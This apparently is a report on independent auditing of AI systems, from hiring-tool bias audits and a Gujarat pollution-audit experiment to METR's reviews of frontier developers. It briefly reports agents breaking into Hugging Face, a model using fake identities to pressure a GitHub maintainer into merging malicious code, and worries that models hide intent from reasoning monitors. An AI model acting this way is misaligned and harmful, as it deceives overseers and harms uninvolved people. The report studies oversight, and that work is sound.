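Auditors who work under contract often get access on the client's terms. Raji and colleagues report that ORCAA's audit of HireVue covered the documentation for only one of the company's assessments and included no independent evaluation of its data or models. HireVue also required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the results. Pymetrics, another maker of hiring software, took part in a "cooperative audit" in which it helped frame the auditors' questions and its contract restricted what they could share.

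A client can influence an audit without restricting its scope. An analysis of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers' supply-chain monitoring found that its audits missed several major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews beforehand. If the hiring tool's vendor chooses which engineers the auditor meets, the auditor may hear only from those who think the tool works.

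Auditors without a contract can choose their own questions and publish what they find, but companies can try to stop them. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements. Instagram threatened legal action against the German group AlgorithmWatch, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society organizations. In practice, auditors often have to either accept access on the client's terms or work independently with little access.

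Raji and colleagues found that every established audit system they surveyed gives auditors some confidential information, and they consider poor access the most significant weakness of AI auditing. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that some companies refuse access to protect trade secrets, while others do not know what an auditor needs and fear sharing too much. The government plans to develop a standard list of the information required for each kind of audit, which would help the second group.

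### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from audits of industrial pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they hired and paid.

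The system already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for filing a false report. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors apparently did not take all the measurements they reported.

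The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
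4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely auditors' readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without warning their auditors. The table compares the results across several air and water pollutants, then for airborne particles alone. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

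| Result | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| All readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| All readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Auditors' favorable readings that were wrong | At least 34% | At least 8% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |

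The third row is calculated from the first two. In the ordinary system, auditors reported 84.5% of readings as within the limit when only 55.7% were, so at least about a third of the favorable readings were wrong. The reform reduced this 28.8-point gap by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more violations under the reform, so better auditors cannot explain the whole difference. This suggests that a regulator can get more honest reports from the auditors it already has.

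Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's focus on the worst polluters. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was below 1.5 times the limit.

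The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests they had their own effect, but they began at the same time for every plant in the reformed system. Two years is also too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. 3ie, which supported the experiment, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still reviewing audit reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues had warned that side payments could easily undermine higher fees if nobody monitored the auditors, so the statewide reform may have worked less well than the version they tested.

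### How far the results apply to AI

The conflict of interest is the same when an AI vendor hires its auditor, and a similar reform could work for hiring tools. A public body could assign an auditor to each vendor for a fixed fee, and a second auditor could recompute the selection rates for one vendor in five. Like a pollution reading, the four-fifths ratio is a number with a legal or contractual limit, and two competent auditors with the same data and definitions should get the same answer.

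Back-checks would work less well for claims about frontier models. There is no standard way to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and two honest teams may disagree because one is better at drawing out the model's abilities. If pay depended on agreement with a second team, auditors might stick to the tests that everyone uses. The model could also change between the audit and the back-check. In Gujarat, the typical gap was 10 days, which is long enough for an AI provider to release an update.

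Random assignment also needs many auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, but there are few frontier AI developers and few teams able to audit them, so a random draw might produce much the same auditor-developer pairs as before. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need a long time to learn a client's business.

Although Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, roughly 30% of eligible plants submitted no audit in a given year. Many AI audits are voluntary. An employer can cancel its contract for a hiring tool that fails an audit, but it has much less influence over a frontier developer, because one employer's business hardly matters to a company of that kind.

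The largest difference between Gujarat's pollution audits and AI audits may be why auditors get things wrong. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution and often chose not to. An AI auditor may approve a hiring tool in good faith because no one thought to test two-column résumés, and independent payment would not correct that mistake. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for changing who selects and pays AI auditors when the claim is easy to measure, but it helps much less when auditors don't yet know how to test the claim.

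### Competence and the supply of auditors

People in the field only partly agree on what an AI auditor should know. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts for *Going pro?*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The interviewees agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience in managing risk, but disagreed on how much of each they need and how to apply it. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these views are, but they suggest that two auditors who both seem qualified might examine the hiring tool quite differently.

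Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors observed the same conditions and disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. In a randomized trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Food inspectors had a health code to apply, but many standards for AI systems and their auditors are still in development.

The UK government estimates that 12,500 people work in AI assurance in Britain, in a market worth about £1 billion in 2024. Third-party firms are a relatively small part of this market, and firms report trouble finding people with the full range of skills. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found no clear route into AI auditing, and firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the trade association techUK, reports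 that investors now require evidence of assurance and that insurers consider it when deciding on coverage, so demand is likely to grow. These figures don't measure how many people could competently audit a frontier model, and no reliable count of qualified auditors is possible until the field agrees on a qualification.

Two international standards cover part of the problem. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organization's AI management system, which is the set of policies and processes it uses to govern its use of AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those systems, including the competence of their auditors. If the hiring tool's vendor obtains a 42001 certificate, the employer can ask whether the certifier follows 42006 and whether a national accreditation body has checked that it does. UKAS, the British accreditation body, has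 been developing accreditation for 42001 certifiers. But a certifier well qualified to audit management systems may know little about testing a model.

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. In particular, certifying a process such as a bias audit could imply that experts agree on how to do it when they do not. Certificates for individuals already existed, but the government found their quality hard to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organization issued any of them.

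The government therefore planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, with auditing as a possible first specialty. According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), BCS, the professional body for computing, now chairs the consortium. Starting with the code and framework is reasonable, but a full professional certificate could take years, and employers are already buying audits. Groves and colleagues also found that certification is "not a silver bullet", and recommend separate tracks for different specialties. Auditors of hiring tools could then qualify without studying cyberweapons, and their certificate would not suggest expertise in that area.

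### Proposed remedies and objections

**Pooled payment and outside assignment.** AI companies could pay into a common fund that pays the auditors, and an outside body could choose each company's auditor. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to provide funding and accreditation. The evidence from Gujarat supports this approach, but the assigning body would have considerable power, and companies might lobby it instead of the auditors. It might also assign a company an auditor who advises its main competitor. Companies should be able to object to an auditor on stated grounds, and the assigning body should publish how often each company does so.

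**Cooling-off periods and rotation.** In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron's collapse, bars a firm from auditing a public company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. The same rule for AI would stop an auditor from approving a vendor's tool and becoming the vendor's finance chief a month later. The Act also requires the lead audit partner to rotate. The objection to both rules is that they use up scarce expertise. A study of partner rotation found few benefits, although companies corrected more past financial statements in the first two years after a change, perhaps because a new partner noticed old errors. For frontier AI, a short ban on moving into senior jobs at a client seems worthwhile, but frequent rotation probably isn't.

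Raji and colleagues surveyed third-party audit systems in other fields and found accreditation in every one where the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. They prefer it to government licensing, which tends to reduce the supply of services, and note that several studies found licensing rules had no meaningful effect on accountants' quality. The main weakness of accreditation is that it tests auditors' competence but not their willingness to report what they find, and the auditors who misreported in Gujarat were certified. Strict entry requirements could also exclude journalists and public-interest groups, so Raji and colleagues would let them qualify.

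**An oversight body for auditors.** Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter requirements. After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that its inspections drove some lower-quality auditors out of the market, and that auditors it could not inspect did worse work. They suggest a similar board for AI that could set independence rules and discipline auditors who break them. But the board's inspectors would have to come from the same small group of experts as the auditors, and very detailed rules might lead auditors to follow checklists instead of using their judgment. The EU has not settled these questions either. The European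 Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop on how qualified and independent such evaluators should be.

If employers could sue an auditor whose carelessness led them to rely on a false report, the auditor would have a financial reason to be thorough. But damages can be far larger than fees. An auditor who charges $50,000 and faces a 1% chance of a $5 million judgment has expected damages equal to the whole fee. Auditors might respond with vaguer conclusions and longer disclaimers, and small organizations might leave the market. Courts would also struggle to decide what counts as careless while the profession has no agreed methods. A cap on damages, perhaps a multiple of the fee, would preserve part of the incentive, provided that it did not protect auditors who knowingly lied.

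**Safe harbors.** A safe harbor is a legal protection for people who meet certain conditions. One version would protect auditors from lawsuits over good-faith testing, including suits under anti-hacking laws. A competitor or criminal could abuse this protection by claiming to be an auditor. Raji and colleagues suggest that professional standards define the limits, and that auditors lose their credentials if they sell confidential information or mishandle data. However, if only accredited auditors are protected, a journalist who tests the hiring tool without the vendor's permission could still be sued.

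Another version would protect the audited company, for instance by making it harder to sue a vendor whose tool has passed an approved audit. This would encourage vendors to pay for audits, but also to look for the easiest one. A rejected applicant could then be worse off than with no audit, because the vendor could use a weak audit as a defense in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It also criticizes New York City's audit law for hiring tools as apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

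## What outside reviews of frontier developers have found

Many of the best-documented outside reviews of frontier developers come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR's *Updates* record around $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. That money makes it less dependent on developers' goodwill, but it still can't review a company that refuses it access.

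### Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage

In summer 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in harmful ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as by secretly corrupting safety research. As Bowman, Wagner and colleagues explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company wrote it to practice for obligations it might later have under its scaling policy.

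Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument in its sabotage risk report and on the planned redactions. The review took about ten weeks, from August 20 to October 28. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier tests. They also questioned staff in writing and in calls.

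One of those questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic's case relied partly on monitoring the reasoning that its models write out before they answer. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, and the monitoring will then give false reassurance. Anthropic first told the reviewers that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When they asked for details, it investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible.

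METR agreed that the risk was very low. It disagreed mainly about whether Opus 4 could hide a bad motive. The reviewers thought the model might have learned to recognize a test, or to conceal its aims, without writing any reasoning about it, though they considered this unlikely given the model's limited abilities. An earlier draft of their review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic dealt with many of these, so the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new.

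The reviewers could verify little for themselves. They wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's written answers, to check whether their answers would match. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let the reviewers contact them privately, but the reviewers had completed only one interview by the time they published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. The reviewers also had no direct way to check Anthropic's estimates of how much its training had scaled up between models. A company trying to deceive its reviewers could probably have succeeded, so this review is closer to AAL-1 than to the higher levels.

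### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained one of them, trying to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. It concluded that even this version fell short of the "High" capability level in its safety framework.

OpenAI asked METR and other outside experts to review the method, and gave them a draft paper, unpublished details of the experiments and a one-hour question session. According to OpenAI's gpt-oss model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked most urgent. It did not adopt those it considered optional, unclear or infeasible in the time available. METR published details of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up in October 2025, about eleven weeks after the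 release of gpt-oss.

This review was narrower than the sabotage review, because the experts were judging how OpenAI had run an experiment. But they gave their advice before the release. Advice is much less useful after a model's weights are published, because the developer can't recall them the way it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

### A sound conclusion with weak support

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of employees who used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

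The reviewers agreed with the report's conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including the results of their own tests. They would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. They published a second review covering the changes they expected Anthropic to make.

The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, but the more useful finding is that the same weak survey could support the same reassuring conclusion about a later model that really was dangerous. It therefore makes sense for auditors of frontier developers to report separately on whether a claim is true and whether the company had good grounds for making it. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model and found its evidence generally clear, so the quality of a company's reasoning can vary a lot between documents.

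### The July 2026 agent incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

An investigation like this starts from an event, so the company has less control over the subject than when it writes a report and invites comments. An outsider can also help work out why the agents acted as they did, because OpenAI has an interest in the least alarming explanation and the public cannot see the agents' reasoning to judge for itself.

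On July 28, METR published an outline of the questions such investigations should answer, the access they might require and how to share the results. Its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident in September, so lawmakers had an account from someone outside OpenAI.

### Two versions of the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. In the public version, it stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From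 figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold at about that point. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

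The public sentence was true by Anthropic's own central estimate, but it understated how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was about it. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out.

### The October 2026 assessment

That review was part of a larger project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees inside the company from August 12 until October 29 and held about 15 interviews there. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

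Anthropic shared much more with the team than it had in 2025. According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included training metrics, computing use, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. The team did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through the review.

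Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The team also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

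Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say which findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, notes that the redacted parts include the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

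Readers of a financial audit don't see the auditor's working papers either. They can rely on the opinion because the auditor has a license, follows published standards, undergoes inspections and may be sued. METR has no comparable system behind it, so readers have to rely more on its reputation and on what it discloses about itself. It disclosed, for instance, that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Mowshowitz adds that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result. But the team also acknowledged that METR could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

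Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, responded that many of the conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The assessment may have hastened this declaration, but Anthropic was already close to making it and gave a different reason.

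News coverage left out some of the assessment's caution. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the claim that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. It omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, which matters because nobody knows how far gains on such tasks carry over to open-ended work.

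### What readers could not see

Companies had withheld much less from METR's earlier reviews. One was the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Another was the short *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, for which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. The table also covers METR's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5, for which Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions, and the unpublished evidence described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

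| Review | What readers could not see | How much it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025, as listed by Sato | Details of OpenAI's answers to a checklist, longer extracts of the model's reasoning, context about an interim report | No effect on the conclusions |
| METR on sabotage, 2025 | Anthropic's checklist answers, and technical details of its training, data filtering and models | Two redactions were material, and the reviewers considered both justified |
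| METR on four companies, early 2026 | Some redacted information | Unimportant to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise |
| METR on Anthropic's February 2026 report | Internal tests, monitoring data and survey responses | Anthropic's argument relied on them substantially |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Nothing removed from the review | No effect |
| METR on acceleration, November 2026 | Most of the evidence the team found most informative | The main findings depended on it |

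Six reviews are too few to establish a pattern, but the review with the deepest access also had the most evidence removed from its public version. This is likely to happen again, because auditors who see more of a company's secrets will have more material that the company wants removed. Deeper access can therefore make the auditor more confident while leaving the public with less evidence to check. One solution is to let someone else read the full version in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress do this by subpoena.

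Anthropic also had the right to veto the entire review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It did not use the veto, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. But if a company did veto a review, the public would probably never learn it existed. The developer and the reviewers decide in their contract whether the developer should have this right.

### Testing by government institutes

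Government institutes also test frontier models before release, with the developers' agreement. In late 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (both since renamed) published joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Publicly known tricks defeated Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most of the US institute's attempts. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best of the models tested alongside it. The institutes described these findings as preliminary. Both models are long out of date, but the tests show that even with limited access, outsiders can compare a developer's new model with competitors' models, which the developer might not choose to do itself.

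Tests of more recent models have raised a different problem, which is that an outside test of an AI agent can affect people who never agreed to take part. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's statement that during a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real person, who maintained a project on the software-sharing site GitHub, into approving malicious code. This was a serious finding about the model, though the institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

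### Whether companies act on the findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined what happened after outsiders reported a problem. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published on frontier models between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings in several steps.

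| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Those that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Those without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

The researchers counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. They also found effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

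The share of warnings that companies ignored may be lower than 86%, because a developer may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the outsider. If companies had quietly fixed half of those 154 problems, they would have dealt with 57% of the significant findings instead of 14%, but the study's figure would still have been 86%. The study would probably also miss the main effects of METR's reviews of Anthropic, which were corrections to documents rather than changes to a model.

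A secret fix, though, is of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, because they can't tell whether anything was fixed and nobody outside the company can check whether the fix worked. Announced fixes may also lack outside verification. After METR reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in October 2026, OpenAI said it had patched those that affected production, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified this. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, modeled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transportation.

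### How typical these cases are

In October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the models under review was low. The reviewers had more effect on the evidence and its presentation than on that conclusion. Their questions led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained its models, and exposed the miscounted survey answer and the overly definite public statement about acceleration.

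All three problems made the company's case look stronger than it was. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt that case, all three would favor the company one time in eight, so this could easily be chance. Reviewers also look hardest for errors that favor the company. Still, one would expect this pattern if people check welcome results less carefully than unwelcome ones, and outsiders are useful partly because they don't share the company's hopes.

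Most of the detailed reviews concern Anthropic, which invited them, so it is harder to know what outsiders would find at other developers. Because a developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline a review, the public record probably overrepresents companies that are confident in their work or unusually willing to take criticism. Even a willing company can narrow a review partway through, as Anthropic did when it dropped the check on its computing power.

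None of METR's reviews described here dealt with hiring, so an employer that rents a hiring tool built on one of these models can't learn from them how often the tool recommends women. The employer can learn how the model's developer behaved when an outsider found a mistake, and can reasonably consider that when deciding how far to trust the developer's other claims.

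## Hybrid schemes: dividing the work between insiders and outsiders

Internal auditors can examine a company's records all year, but people outside the company have little reason to believe them. Outside auditors are more credible but usually see less. A hybrid scheme tries to combine these advantages by having internal and outside auditors divide the work or rely on each other's results. For example, a company that sells a hiring tool could have its own auditors check every change to the tool during the year, and an outside firm could test their work each December and report to the employers who use the tool.

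Hybrid schemes take several forms:

| Arrangement | What insiders do | What outsiders do | Who answers for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-sourced internal audit | Lead the audit and report to the board | Supply specialist skills | The company's chief audit executive |
| Reliance on internal audit | Test controls during the year | Check that work, add their own tests and give an opinion | The outside auditor |
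| Review of a risk report | Write the report | Question it and publish a response | Each side, for its own document |
| Reciprocal testing | Let a competitor test their models | Run the competitor's tests | The company that ran the tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Provide access and answer questions | Investigate from inside the company | The evaluators |

The last three stretch the definition, because a developer's safety staff may do the insiders' share of the work instead of internal auditors in the strict sense. These schemes are still hybrids in practice, because the outsiders' conclusions depend heavily on evidence and access that insiders provide.

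### Co-sourced internal audit

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways for a frontier developer to staff its internal audit function. It can employ the whole team, hire an outside firm to do everything, or co-source, with its own chief audit executive leading a mix of employees and outside specialists. Employing the whole team or co-sourcing exposes fewer secrets than full outsourcing but raises more doubts about independence. Gomez and colleagues see an advantage in co-sourcing because the chief audit executive can give different people different levels of access.

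Suppose a developer wants to audit the filter that stops its model from helping with biological weapons. Few people know both how to audit and enough biology to judge the filter's mistakes. The chief audit executive could hire a biologist for six weeks to grade a sample of blocked and unblocked answers, while employees examine the filter's code and logs. The biologist would not need to see the model's weights.

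Co-sourcing makes internal auditors more competent, but it doesn't turn their work into a third-party audit. The biologist works for the chief audit executive, and the findings go to the board. If the developer told customers that "outside experts" had audited its filter, it would be claiming a kind of independence the arrangement didn't have.

Fully outsourcing the internal audit creates another risk if the same firm is also the company's outside auditor, because the firm would be checking its own work. Arthur Andersen did internal audit work for Enron while also auditing its accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act now bars that combination for American public companies, and the same rule would make sense for AI.

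### How outside auditors rely on internal audit

Accountants have detailed rules for using internal auditors' work. The main international standard is ISA 610, *Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, which the IAASB revised in 2013. It applies to audits of financial statements, so it does not bind someone who audits a hiring tool. But ISAE 3000 contains a shorter version for other kinds of claims, and the reasoning is easy to apply to AI audits.

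Under ISA 610, the outside auditor first judges the internal audit function on three points:

1. **Objectivity.** Do the function's position in the company and its policies protect it from the managers it examines?
2. **Competence.** Do its staff have the skills and resources for this work?
3. **Method.** Does it work in a systematic and disciplined way, with quality control?

If the function fails on any of these, the outside auditor may not use its work. For example, a team that reports to the head of product fails on the first point, and a team of accountants who have never tested an AI model may fail on the second.

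If the function passes, the outside auditor decides how much of its work to use. They must do more themselves when the work involves more judgment, when the risk of a material error is higher, or when the internal auditors are less objective or less competent. The outside auditor must make all the significant judgments. Applied to the hiring tool, the rules might divide the work like this:

| Task | Reliance on the vendor's internal auditors |
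|---|---|
| Checking that a bias test came before each release | Substantial, because the dates leave little room for judgment |
| Recalculating selection rates from the logs | Partial, with the outside auditor repeating a sample |
| Deciding whether the test applications resemble real ones | Little, because this takes judgment and an error would affect every result |
| Concluding whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule | None |

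The outside auditor then has to test the internal audit work they plan to use. They read the internal auditors' reports and check that the work was properly planned, supervised and documented, and that its conclusions follow from the evidence. They must also redo some of the work.

ISA 610 separately covers "direct assistance", in which internal auditors carry out tests under the outside auditor's supervision. The internal auditors may not make significant judgments or work on matters they have already reported on to the company. Some countries, including the United Kingdom, prohibit direct assistance.

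The outside auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion, even when using the internal team's work. An auditor who approves the hiring tool can't blame the vendor's staff for a mistake in work the auditor chose to use. American rules start from a similar separation. According to Governance Authority's glossary entry *Internal Audit Independence*, the outside auditor stays independent of the company and separately considers the internal function's work.

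### What reliance saves and what it misses

Suppose the vendor changed its tool's instructions 200 times last year, and its internal auditors spent three hours checking the bias test for each change. An outside auditor would need 600 hours to repeat every check. One who relied on the internal auditors might spend 40 hours judging their competence and files and 60 hours redoing 20 randomly chosen checks, a saving of 500 hours.

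The smaller sample is good at catching careless work. If the internal auditors wrongly approved 20 of the 200 changes, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 89% of the time. The outside auditor would then have good reason to look further.

But suppose the internal auditors applied their test perfectly, and the test file contains no two-column résumés, which the vendor's software scrambles. The outside auditor could redo all 200 checks and get the same favorable results. The outside auditor's opinion would then have the same gap as the internal auditors' method.

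A small amount of new testing would be much more useful here. If 5% of real résumés have two columns, 60 applications drawn at random from employers' records have a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor would compare each résumé with the text the software extracted from it, which might take a day. This suggests that an outside auditor should spend much of the time saved by relying on internal work on designing new tests rather than repeating old ones.

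Internal auditors also pass on to outside auditors their view of which risks matter. If they never considered that the tool might treat career breaks as a sign of poor performance, their files will contain no work on it, and an outsider who starts from those files may not think of it either. Outside auditors can reduce this problem by writing their own list of risks before they read the internal auditors' plan. This takes little effort, but it helps less when both teams trained in the same place or use the same public tests.

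Reviews of a developer's risk report have a similar limitation. The company argues that its model is safe, and the reviewers look for weak steps in the argument. This uses scarce reviewers efficiently, and METR's reviews of Anthropic exposed evidence that didn't support the claims the company had based on it. But the company chooses which risks the report covers. Reviewers can judge a bad argument about sabotage more easily than they can notice that the report omits some other risk, so it would help if they could add a topic of their own to each report.

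### Developers testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment, meaning behavior at odds with what developers and users intend, and published the results that August. Each company ran its own tests and relaxed some of its models' external safeguards so the other could test them. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

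The results showed differences between the companies' models that neither company would have seen as clearly by testing only its own. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more errors. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. These models are long out of date, but the arrangement is still of interest because competitors have skills that few other outsiders have.

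A competitor also has little reason to become too friendly with the company it audits. If anything, it benefits from finding faults, so readers might discount a harsh report. If the exercise became routine, however, both companies might prefer to be polite, because each would know that its rival was about to publish a report on it. They also share an interest in persuading the public that frontier AI is manageable, and neither is likely to criticize a practice that both follow.

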